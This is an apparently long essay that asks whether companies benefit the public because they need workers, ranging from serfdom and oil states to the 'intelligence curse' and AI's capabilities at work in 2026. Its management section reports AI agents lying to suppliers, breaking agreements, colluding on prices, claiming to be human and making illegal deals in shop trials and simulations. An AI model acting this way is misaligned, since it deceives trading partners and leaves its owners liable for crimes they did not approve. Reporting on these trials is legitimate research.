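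Employers use more force when they want people to work harder. Each extra unit of force, g, lets the employer cut the reward for success by one unit. That saves 0.8 units on average if the worker succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but only 0.3 if the worker succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The employer adds force until one more unit costs as much as it saves. Anything that makes the work more valuable, such as a higher price for sugar or cotton, also increases coercion.

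In the model, employers threaten workers less when those workers have better options elsewhere. Such workers are more expensive to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort and has less use for force. Scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, but it also raises what they could earn elsewhere, which discourages it. Coercion grows if the first effect is larger.

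A free worker usually gains from having a more productive employer, since there is more to share, but in the model a coerced worker loses, because a more productive employer wants more effort and uses more force to get it. Coercion in the model raises output but always lowers total welfare, so an estate that coerces its workers could look efficient in its accounts while doing net harm.

In eighteenth-century Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, the law let lords force serfs to work, and lords who needed workers more treated them worse. Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, analysed 11,349 villages using a tax register of 1757 that lists how much forced labour each village owed its lord. Lords extracted more forced labour where there was more land per worker, as Domar predicted, though the effect was moderate and levelled off where people were very scarce. Differences between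 governments cannot explain this result, because all the villages were under the same crown and laws. Towns in the region were too weak to offer serfs much of an alternative, and the crown forbade landlords to compete for one another's serfs. It would be risky to generalise from one country, and Klein and Ogilvie allow that politics may still explain most of the difference between east and west.

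Planters still had an incentive to coerce workers after slavery ended. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, Dippel, Greif and Trefler study 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from emancipation in 1838 until 1913. Freed people could farm small plots on unused land instead of working on the plantations. According to the paper, planters who wanted cheap labour could lobby the government to evict or imprison these smallholders. Workers could still legally refuse a plantation job, but these measures left them worse off if they did.

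Companies that retaliate against whistleblowers use a much milder form of the same method. If an employee who speaks out can never find another job in the industry, their options outside the company are worse, and their colleagues learn that the same could happen to them. The OpenAI staff were in the opposite position, because Microsoft offered all of them jobs.

The labour argument therefore omits the condition that workers can leave for something worth having. That ability comes from other employers, from land or savings of their own, and from a state that will not force them back. A company's need for workers does not create these conditions, and an employer who needs workers badly has a motive to undermine them all.

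Domar also considered what happens as the need fades in a society without technical progress. Population grows until a free labourer earns barely enough to live on and costs hardly more than a slave. Owning slaves then becomes pointless, and "they become free provided they stay poor". A company that could do without workers would likewise have no reason to hold anyone by force or to pay them.

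## Do customers, competition, law and owners explain the benefit better?

Workers are only one of the groups a company has to satisfy. In the worked example, buyers gained $400 from the firm and workers gained $100. Needing workers also doesn't ensure that a company treats them well, since an employer who needs them badly may coerce them. Most economists would explain the good that companies do by pointing to customers, competitors, the law and owners, all of which could in principle discipline a company with no staff. If these account for most of the benefit, replacing the staff with machines should matter much less.

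### Customers and competition

The economist David Friedman explains in *Arguments Against My Previous Post* that a firm learns what people want through prices. Its costs reflect the value of its inputs to the people who supply them, and its revenue reflects the value of its products to buyers. If it makes its products worse, customers buy from someone else.

According to the first welfare theorem, a central result in economics, trade leads to a Pareto efficient outcome if every market is competitive and there is a market for everything people care about. Pareto efficient means that no change can make one person better off without making another worse off.

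To prove this, suppose some other arrangement would leave Anna better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, the goods she would get must cost more than her income, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's goods must cost at least as much as their income, or they could have bought something they liked better. Together, these goods cost more than everyone's combined income. But that income, which includes firms' profits, equals the value of everything the economy has and makes. Each firm was already producing whatever was worth most at those prices, so the economy could not provide the better arrangement.

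The theorem assumes that no buyer or seller is big enough to move prices, that buyers know what they are getting, and that people always want a little more of something. It also assumes that nobody causes harm without paying for it. Real economies violate most of these assumptions, but where they roughly hold, competition pushes even selfish firms towards making what people will pay for.

The proof doesn't require anyone to work, but it also doesn't guarantee an income to people whose labour becomes worthless. Suppose an economy bakes 100 loaves a day, and a worker earns 60 while an owner keeps 40. If machines take over the baking and the worker's labour becomes worthless, the owner gets all 100. That outcome is also efficient, because feeding the worker would leave the owner with less bread. The theorem rules out waste, but it takes as given what each person has to sell, which for most people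 is mainly their labour. Friedman concedes a related point, that ten dollars from a rich person influences a firm as much as ten dollars from a poor one, although the poor person probably needs the money more.

Evidence suggests that competition passes most of the gains from new technology to the public. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) used how closely American profits followed productivity gains between 1948 and 2001 to estimate that innovators at first keep about 7 per cent of the gain from an innovation. Their share shrinks by about a fifth each year as rivals catch up, and by his estimate they keep only 2.2 per cent over the innovation's whole life.

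That benefit is much larger than bargaining over wages could produce in any one company, and it is probably the best single reason to doubt that labour is the main explanation. But the estimate separates innovators from everyone else, and nearly everyone else in those years lived on wages, their own or a relative's. We can't tell from it who would receive the other 98 per cent if most people had no pay to spend.

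### Law

Customers do little about harm that falls on other people. Suppose the firm in the worked example could prevent its $200 of pollution damage with a filter that costs $50. The owner has no reason to buy it. If the law charges the firm for the damage, the filter becomes the cheaper choice. Buying it lowers the owner's profit from $150 to $100 but raises the firm's net social benefit from $450 to $600. A court can award damages afterwards, a government can tax the pollution as it happens, or a regulator can require the filter.

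American air pollution suggests that the law has mattered a great deal. Nicholas Muller estimates in *Longrun Environmental Accounting in the US Economy* that air pollution did damage worth about 30 per cent of national output in the years after the Second World War, and less than 10 per cent in 2016. Output minus pollution damage grew more slowly than output itself before Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, and faster afterwards.

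The need for workers cannot explain that change, because polluting companies needed workers both before and after 1970. The law may not explain all of it either, since the economy was also moving from heavy industry to services. Leaded petrol is a clearer example of the law's effect. Companies kept selling it for decades after people knew that lead was poisonous, until one government after another ended its sale. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

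### Owners and the limits of corporate power

Companies' profits also go to people. In the worked example, replacing the workers with $400 machines leaves the workers $100 worse off and raises the owner's profit by $200. If the workers owned half the firm, they would get $100 of that extra profit, which would make up for their loss.

Few workers own anything like that much. According to the Federal Reserve's figures on household wealth, the richest tenth of American households hold almost nine tenths of the shares that households own, and the poorer half hold about 1 per cent. Owners also can't be relied on to protect the neighbours. An owner who is one of a thousand people breathing the factory's smoke suffers about 20 cents of the $200 damage but would pay the whole $50 for the filter.

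Jenner and Treutlein, and also Arbital, noted that any company is limited in what it can do against rivals and governments. The English East India Company shows what a company may do without those limits. In 1765 it acquired the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men. The company kept collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769 and 1770. Historians' estimates of the number of people who died range from about one million to ten million.

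The East India Company always relied on huge numbers of Indian soldiers, weavers and farmers. It became less dangerous because Parliament tightened control over it, and in 1858 the Crown took over the government of India. Limited power therefore seems a better explanation than the need for workers for why most companies do only limited harm, but it doesn't explain why companies are useful.

### Industries that need workers and do great harm

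Tobacco companies show that needing workers is not enough to make a company beneficial. Smoking kills more than seven million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, yet Philip Morris International relies on labour about as much as Walmart does, if revenue per employee is used as a crude measure. Philip Morris took in about $38 billion in 2024 with about 83,000 employees, or roughly $455,000 per employee, compared with about $325,000 at Walmart.

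The historian Robert Proctor (2013) estimates in *Why ban the sale of cigarettes?* that smoking causes about one death for every million cigarettes, and that manufacturers make about a cent of profit per cigarette, or $10,000 per death. A million cigarettes fill 50,000 packs. If a life is worth $6 million, a figure American regulators have used, smokers' enjoyment would make up for the deaths only if they valued each pack at $120 more than its price. Even at $2 million a life, they would have to value it at $40 more.

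Most smokers began as teenagers, and about two thirds of American smokers say they want to stop, so their buying cigarettes despite the known risk is weak evidence that the pleasure is worth it to them. Cigarettes therefore count against the customer explanation as much as the labour one, since buyers choose them and competition between makers only makes them cheaper. Smoking among American adults fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to less than 15 per cent as people learned of the danger and governments taxed cigarettes and restricted where people could smoke. Employees also played a part. Jeffrey Wigand, a former research chief at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, publicly accused it in the 1990s of misleading people about nicotine.

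Pollution provides a broader test. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, estimated the damage that each American industry did through air pollution in 2002. Using a model that links emissions to air quality, health and other losses, they added one ton of a pollutant at each of about 10,000 sources in turn, recalculated the national damage and used the difference as the price of that ton. They then compared each industry's total damage with its value added, which is its revenue minus what it spends on inputs other than labour, land and capital.

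In seven industries the damage was clearly greater than the value added.

| Industry | Damage divided by value added | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Burning solid waste | 6.7 | $4.9 billion |
| Oil-fired electricity | 5.1 | $1.8 billion |
| Sewage treatment | 4.7 | $2.1 billion |
| Coal-fired electricity | 2.2 | $53.4 billion |
| Stone quarrying | 1.9 | $0.5 billion |
| Marinas | 1.5 | $2.2 billion |
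| Other petroleum and coal products | 1.4 | $0.7 billion |

Value added includes wages, so these industries did damage valued at more than everything they paid their workers and owners combined. The coal plants needed their staff, but that did not protect the people downwind. Early deaths made up 94 per cent of the damage from coal.

The ratios depend heavily on the dollar value placed on a life. Muller and colleagues used $6 million for an average worker and less for older people. Coal's ratio drops to 0.8 with a value of $2 million and rises to 5.6 if every death counts as $6 million regardless of age. The ranking of the industries hardly changes. The figures in the table leave out carbon dioxide and harm to water and soil.

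An industry with a ratio above one may still do more good than harm, because value added leaves out what buyers gain beyond the price. The firm in the worked example has value added of $750. With coal's ratio of 2.2, it would do $1,650 of damage, and its benefits would equal that damage only if buyers valued each $10 unit at $24 instead of $14. People may well value electricity at more than twice its price, so coal power could still have been better than no power. It is much harder to justify coal power when the alternative is cleaner power, or the same plants with better filters. Muller and colleagues put the gain from an efficient limit on the power plants' sulphur dioxide at about $30 billion a year. They also caution that sewage plants and waste burners provide services, such as clean rivers, whose value their fees may not reflect.

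### Companies that employ few people

If companies were beneficial because they need workers, those with hardly any workers should be noticeably worse for society. There is little sign of this. WhatsApp had 55 employees and about 450 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014. Craigslist, a classified advertising website, had a few dozen staff between 2000 and 2007. *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (Seamans and Zhu, 2014) estimates that it saved advertisers about $5 billion in those years. Local newspapers lost much of that money, so the net gain was smaller. Nvidia, which designs the chips that run most AI, had revenue of about $3.6 million per employee in its 2025 financial year, about eight times as much as the tobacco company Philip Morris International.

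However, the number of employees is a poor measure of how much a company depends on workers. WhatsApp would have struggled to replace its 55 employees, which, by the reasoning in the bargaining table, gave each of them a strong position. The company also relied on the staff of phone networks and on users who could afford phones because they had jobs. These cases show that a company can serve hundreds of millions of people with very few employees, but not what it would do if it needed no workers and its customers had no wages.

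Some mines and oil fields come closer, because the people nearby neither work there nor buy the output. In a reply to readers of the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine quote the historian Frederick Cooper's description of oil as a "spigot economy". Oil production needs few workers, many of them foreign, and whoever controls the tap collects the money.

In Ogoniland, in Nigeria's Niger Delta, decades of spills from pipelines and wells, some caused by thieves and saboteurs, polluted farmland and creeks. Shell ran most of the oil production there until it withdrew in 1993. In 2011 the United Nations Environment Programme found that people in one community were drinking water with more than 900 times the recommended limit of benzene, which causes cancer. Shell also produced oil and gas off Norway, where crews are also small relative to revenue, without comparable harm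 to people on shore. Norway had stricter laws and a government able to enforce them. It also pressed oil companies to hire and buy locally, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the law. But where local people had little leverage as workers or customers, how the company treated them seems to have depended mostly on the state.

### Governments that live on oil

Some states have also needed their people's work less. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that lives largely on payments for a resource, usually from foreigners. These payments are rents, meaning income well above the cost of production.

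If a government takes 30 per cent of income in tax, schooling that raises someone's pay by $1,000 a year brings it $300 a year. A government that lives on oil and collects no income tax gets none of that increase. Educated citizens may also be better at organising against their rulers, which gives an autocrat a second reason not to build schools. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the theory to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who observed that a government with oil money is independent of its citizens and can afford to bribe or coerce its opponents. Later writers summarised the theory as "no representation without taxation", a reversal of the American revolutionary slogan.

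The resource curse is the broader claim that countries rich in natural resources tend to have worse government, slower growth or poorer citizens than they otherwise would. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) reports that most statistical studies link resource income to worse results for ordinary people, including lower spending on health and education, fewer children in secondary school and more deaths among children under five. Brookings' *Even a corrupt government may transfer resource revenues to citizens* describes the link between resource wealth and weaker governance as widely documented.

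But Eibl and Hertog also explain why many of these results may be wrong. The usual method compares countries with the same income per person. Suppose a country would have had $3,000 per person without oil, and oil adds $8,000. The studies compare it with countries that earn $11,000 per person from factories and offices. Those countries have probably had good schools for a long time, so the oil country looks bad next to them even if oil has improved its schools. A few studies avoid this problem by basing the comparison only on information from before the oil arrived, and these find that resources improved health and education.

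Oil's effect on politics is disputed too. Smith and Waldner argue that if oil helps keep autocrats in power, it does so almost only in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They say the small Gulf states are a biased sample because we see only the ones that survived, and that the effect disappears when they correct for this. Oil producers in Latin America have become democratic since the early 1980s, and in some places oil may have helped new democracies last. A 2009 paper by Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad also challenged the claim that resources slow growth or damage institutions. A writer for the Global Anticorruption Blog who had been convinced of the curse for many years said in *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?* that the paper made them reconsider.

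So oil money probably gives rulers less reason to invest in their people, but it doesn't determine what they do. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both were desperately poor when their long-serving autocrats took power in the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the oil states whose citizens mostly live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

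Eibl and Hertog think fear of being overthrown explains the difference. Oman's rulers faced organised rebels who wanted to take over the central government, and they used oil money to win over the rebels' potential supporters. Across many countries, oil states that faced such a threat had secondary school enrolment about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than those that did not. Separatist movements had no such effect, presumably because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own country. On this account, a ruler who doesn't need people's work may still serve them because they could remove him.

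Norway and Botswana did not need a rebellion. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and it put its oil income into a fund that was worth over $300,000 per citizen by 2025. But Norway is a weaker test of the theory than it looks. Oil supplies only about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, so the Norwegian government still depends on people who work and pay tax.

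Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966, and prospectors found diamonds there the next year. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2003), in *An African Success Story*, report that Botswana's income per person grew faster than any other country's over the next 35 years. They credit much of this to institutions, including a tradition of public assemblies where people could criticise their chiefs. They also point out that the country's leaders owned cattle and so gained from secure property and better roads. Diamond mines employ few people, but the government still spent much of the diamond income on schools, clinics and roads. Inequality and unemployment remain very high. When the governing party finally lost an election in 2024, it handed over power peacefully.

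### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the rentier theory to AI. They argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes or profits and because they can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Silicon Valley companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because they needed programmers. If AI can do almost all work better and more cheaply, a state can live on taxes from AI companies, and companies can live on what their AI systems produce, so neither gets any return from spending money on people.

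Drago and Laine argue that a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has no reason to pay for schools. This is their answer to the common reply that people will always want human teachers, which may well be true of parents. Companies would not necessarily run out of customers either, because owners of land, energy, data centres and robots could trade with one another, and governments and very rich people would have projects to pay for. Drago and Laine expect the curse to be worse than oil's, partly because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving.

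They see two proven ways out: a government strong and honest enough to share the money, as in Norway, or an economy that still needs many people. They have less faith in the threat of revolt, because a regime could take back its concessions, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolts hopeless. Eibl and Hertog disagree on the first point. They argue that welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them helps opponents mobilise people. But they don't consider a state that can crush any opposition, which may be the stronger reason to doubt that the threat of revolt would work.

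Readers of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong raised other objections. One rejected the standard account of the resource curse and said Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything. That criticism seems fair, given how divided the research is. The same reader argued that AI able to run the whole economy would already be able to cause a catastrophe, so unemployment is a secondary worry. The authors replied that both dangers deserve work. Another reader thought AI-assisted coups, propaganda and lobbying would do more damage, and sooner, than the loss of economic power. The authors answered that coups and lobbying get easier once people have no economic role.

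AI also differs from oil in that an oil field keeps its value whoever else owns one, while an AI company that stops investing can fall behind within months. If several companies sell equally good AI, competition will shrink their profits and pass the gains to their customers. That could help people who have money to spend, but it would also leave the government less to tax, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a model of an automated Britain. Automation could also make food, medicine and housing much cheaper. If it cut the cost of supporting someone from $20,000 a year to $2,000, a government that cared only slightly about its people could support ten times as many for the same money.

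### What carries over from a state to a company

The basic reasoning does apply to companies. An organisation responds to the people who supply its income or could take away its power, and if there are fewer of them, it has fewer people to please. An automated mining company that sells to automated factories would be in much the same position as a ruler who sells oil abroad.

Most companies differ from oil states in other ways, however. People can often change supplier far more easily than they can leave their country. A company usually has to sell something to get money, while a state can tax people who get nothing in return and imprison those who object. Companies are also subject to a government, whereas governments normally have no comparable authority above them. And companies never provided most of the services that rentier states neglect. They train their own staff but have mostly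 left schools, hospitals and courts to others, so they have less to withdraw from the general public.

For these reasons, the analogy probably applies better to companies' effect on governments than to companies themselves. If a few AI companies supplied most of a state's revenue, its officials would have a strong reason to keep them happy and less reason to regulate them. The companies could then behave worse even if their goals stayed the same.

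### What the other explanations depend on

Competition can continue without human workers, since automated firms can undercut one another just as other firms do. Customers' influence is less secure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that American consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and that about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. If that pay disappeared and nothing replaced it, firms would compete just as hard for the business of owners, governments and other firms. Even if people stayed comfortable on benefits or investments, their share of all spending could shrink until few companies had much reason to consider them.

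The law depends on voters, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep representing their citizens. Those taxes might also be hard to collect. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing, because British firms pay most of their gains from AI to its foreign owners as licence fees and deduct the fees from their taxable profit. A firm that earned $100 from automation and paid $95 of it in fees would owe tax on $5.

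Enforcing the law also takes people, including inspectors, jurors and police officers. In a sample collected by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed 17 per cent of the corporate frauds that sources outside management revealed. Strikes have also helped people win laws that their votes alone did not. A state that replaced its officials and soldiers with machines could still have the power to restrain companies. Whether it used that power for the public would depend more on elections, because there would be fewer officials who might refuse orders and fewer workers who might strike.

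For people who already own enough, ownership depends least on work. Shareholders receive dividends whether or not they have jobs, provided that the law still protects shares and that owners keep control of automated companies, which some writers doubt. But most people can buy shares only by saving from their wages. The poorer half of American households own about 1 per cent of the shares, so they would have very little to live on if their wages stopped.

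## Which company functions still need people?

Nearly every company still needed people in late 2026, though for fewer tasks than a few years earlier. Companies need people for work that machines can't do well enough, for dealing with customers or business partners who insist on a human, and for jobs that the law requires a person to do, however good the machines are.

The reason a company still needs people for a job affects how long the need will last and how much bargaining power it gives the worker. If machines can't do the job, the need lasts until they can, and a worker with a rare skill can charge a lot in the meantime. If customers prefer a person, that preference may weaken once the machine is much cheaper. If the law requires a person, the need lasts until legislators repeal the requirement or companies find a way around it, but it may give the worker little power because almost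 anyone can often meet the requirement.

Employing people because they cost less than machines is different from needing them. A café that employs a barista only because a coffee robot costs more could manage without the barista if it had to.

| Function | What AI did by late 2026 | Why companies still needed people |
|---|---|---|
| Physical production | Drove taxis and helped run orderly factories | Robots coped badly with places nobody had arranged for them |
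| Office work | Produced many single documents as well as professionals do | AI failed at most whole projects, and its work needed checking |
| Research | Proved theorems, wrote code and analysed data | People chose the questions and did most of the physical experiments |
| Sales and service | Negotiated small deals and answered routine questions | AI failed some customers, and others wanted a person |
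| Management | Ran small shops | AI managers were easy to fool and broke rules |
| Legal representation and accountability | Drafted documents | The law required a person |

### Physical production

AI has replaced people least in physical work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that robots other than self-driving vehicles still struggle in unstructured environments. Even robotaxi companies employ people to clean and repair the cars and to guide those that get stuck.

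Factories can automate further because the owner can design the building around the machines. For years, the Japanese company Fanuc has run production lines where robots build other robots for weeks at a time with nobody on the floor. Engineers still design those lines, repair them and set them up for new products. A plumber or care worker, by contrast, works in several different rooms a day, and no company can rearrange them all to suit a robot.

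Some AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) now hire people for physical work. Bélisle-Pipon's *When AI Rents Humans* describes RentAHuman, a marketplace for this work. An agent splits its goal into small tasks and defines each one in advance. A person does the task, proves it with evidence such as a photograph, and receives a fixed payment in cryptocurrency. Jobs range from collecting parcels to touching grass for an agent, though the latter seems more like a publicity stunt than a business need.

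The marketplace shows how a company could depend completely on human bodies without treating anyone well. The software can't collect a parcel, but any adult nearby can, so the people compete with one another and none of them has much bargaining power. They also see only one step of the plan, and someone who doesn't know that the box they are carrying is part of a fraud can't refuse to take part or expose it. Bélisle-Pipon, who studies health ethics, fears that the same arrangement in hospitals would produce care workers who answer to an algorithm instead of the patient.

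### Office work

Two tests of office work give very different impressions of how much AI can do. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced one of them, GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on real work such as a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's version with a human one without knowing which is which. In September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional on just under half the tasks. By April 2026, GPT‑5.5 did so on 84.9 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

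Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on whole projects instead. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork and include architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. GPT-5.5, which did well on GDPval, succeeded on only 6.3 per cent of these projects.

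Both results are valid, because the tests set different kinds of work. GDPval gives the model a clear request and all the files it needs, and marks a single attempt. The Remote Labor Index asks for finished work that may combine drawings, 3D models and video, and one bad part can spoil the whole. Asked to redesign a bathroom for one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are so self-contained that even a high score would not show that AI could do a whole job. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking to the client.

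Scores on the harder test are rising quickly, however. In the July 2026 results from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, completed 15.8 per cent of the projects, up from a best score of 2.5 per cent less than a year earlier. Models have improved since. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models with one another on the GDPval tasks and ranks them using the Elo system from chess. In late November it rated Fable 5.2 at 1830 and Fable 5.1, released two months earlier, at 1767. Under the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer the newer model's work about 59 per cent of the time. These ratings can't be converted into a success rate against people.

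A low success rate can make AI uneconomic even when each attempt is cheap. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. Suppose a client lets the AI try first and hires a freelancer if it fails. If every attempt costs $150 and 15.8 per cent succeed, the client saves money only on projects for which a freelancer would charge more than about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158). Cheaper attempts would lower that threshold, but having to check the results raises it. If half of the $150 attempts succeeded, the threshold would fall to $300.

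Companies still need people to check AI's work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. A company that automated both the work and the checking would probably send out a lot of bad work without noticing.

AI also struggles to meet strict professional standards, which matter in work such as accounting because a tax return that is mostly right is still wrong. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on 50 professional tax assignments, and the best model meets a 95 per cent standard on only 10.8 per cent of attempts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 69 per cent on routine business workflows in September, but met every criterion on only 31 per cent of attempts at questions about professional documents.

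Companies tend to give AI most of a job and keep people for the risky part. OpenAI's finance team used its coding agent, Codex, to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. Its communications team tested an agent that would handle low-risk speaking requests and pass the others to a person. OpenAI is advertising its own product here, but the division of labour is plausible and fits the test results.

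Workers may become more interchangeable when AI can do part of their work. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 Upwork freelancers between 2021 and March 2026. In the categories most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. Education, work history and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. Clients still needed freelancers but seemed to care less about who they hired, which weakens freelancers' bargaining power even if most of the jobs survive.

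AI also creates some work. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, cites a Guardian report of a sharp rise in job advertisements for people to fix poor AI output, though freelancers complain that clients offer too little pay for it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies profit from that kind of work, and the finding does not rule out that other freelancers are getting fewer projects.

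### Research

AI can already do some research that few people could. An internal version of GPT-5.5 helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be to guarantee that some pattern appears, and a computer program checked the proof. AI systems have since proved far more famous results. In biology, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz used GPT-5.5 Pro to analyse the activity of nearly 28,000 genes in 62 samples, a job he said would have taken his team months.

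Someone still had to collect those samples and decide they were worth studying. Drug companies also have to test their products on human volunteers to get regulatory approval. But customers rarely care whether a person or a machine discovered a drug, and the law seldom requires a human researcher. Research jobs therefore depend almost entirely on people being better than machines at some of the work, and companies could quickly stop needing research staff if that changed.

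### Sales and customer service

Vending machines and websites have sold things without a salesperson for decades, and AI extends this to sales that involve some haggling. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded real belongings for the company's employees, advertising items, making offers and closing deals without asking anyone for approval. The buyers and sellers were colleagues, so the trial doesn't show how the agents would handle strangers trying to cheat them.

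In simulations, AI seems able to handle almost all customer service, but it has had more trouble with real customers. GPT-5.5 scored 98 per cent on a test of telephone-company support in which another AI model played the customer. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to replace 45 call-centre workers with a chatbot, then reversed the decision and admitted mistakes, according to *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents, but a year later the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

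It is hard to tell from cases like these whether customers want a person or just a solution to their problem. Someone who asks a chatbot for a human agent may be happy with a better chatbot. The preference for a person is likely to last longer where human contact is part of what people are paying for, as with a therapist or a live musician, or where a business partner wants to know whom to blame if a large contract goes wrong.

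### Management

The best-known trial of an AI manager is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in an office lunchroom for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Anthropic later reported that the model at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and that the shop lost money, with employees talking the model into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss.

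A second phase, with newer models, better tools and more shops in New York and London, made a profit. But The Decoder reports that the AI remained easy to manipulate and made legal errors. It was willing to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for future delivery, which American law has banned since 1958, and it offered someone a security job below California's minimum wage. Human shopkeepers might not have known about the onion law either, but most would have hesitated to set a wage without checking the legal minimum.

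Andon Labs has since put agents called Luna and Mona in charge of physical retail businesses. Distill Intelligence, which tracks company news, reports that Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor (roughly $5,000) in sales, but sales alone don't show whether the business made a profit.

Vending-Bench, also from Andon Labs, tests management over a longer period in simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and manages stock, prices, fees and suppliers who may try to cheat it. The score is the average of five runs. When Andon Labs introduced Vending-Bench 2, it estimated that a good strategy would earn more than $60,000 in the year, far more than any model earned at the time.

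Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes another version, run in the summer of 2026, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on the same street and could email one another under false names. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Competition holds down everyone's earnings, so this figure isn't comparable with the $60,000.

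The models began to coordinate prices once they knew they were competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. It was the most profitable manager, but a sensible company would have to supervise it. Price fixing is a crime in the United States, and managers can go to prison for it. A court can't imprison a model, so it would have to look for a person who was responsible.

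These trials show that AI could run a very small business by late 2026, with people stocking the shelves and taking responsibility for its mistakes, but they don't show that it could run a large one. A shop manager can learn from a bad week, whereas the head of an airline may have to decide whether to order aircraft that will fly for 25 years, and a simulated vending machine doesn't test that kind of judgement.

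### Directors, lawyers and signatures

The law requires people mostly at the top of a company. Delaware, the legal home of most of the largest American companies, requires a corporation's board to have at least one member and every member to be a natural person, meaning a human rather than a company. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director who is a natural person, but lets other companies fill the remaining seats. Software has no legal personality, so it can't be a director in either place. Since November 2025, new directors of UK companies have also had to prove their identity to the companies register, which makes it harder to register a fictitious director.

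These rules don't require a company to have any other staff. A corporation with one human director and no employees would be legal in Delaware. Nearly every American state has also adopted a rule that two computer programs can form a valid contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms. A company is still bound by what its software agrees to. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible for a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised.

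A director can use AI as an adviser without limit, but probably can't simply obey it. British directors must exercise independent judgement, so one who approved a program's proposals without reading them would risk breaking the law. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that directors already use AI to get through board papers and to draft challenging questions for meetings. It treats the decision to adopt AI as part of the board's job of setting strategy. A board that adopts AI agents must then monitor them so that they stay on task and don't harm the company or the public. The paper does not consider whether a board could hand its decisions over to AI.

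It also explains why the monitoring duty may be weak in practice. Lawsuits over directors' duty to act in the company's best interests are extremely rare, and judges avoid second-guessing business decisions. The duty also does little to protect staff. Although the law protects the director's own post, a British board that replaces its workers with AI is probably safe from challenge if the minutes show that it considered their interests, even superficially.

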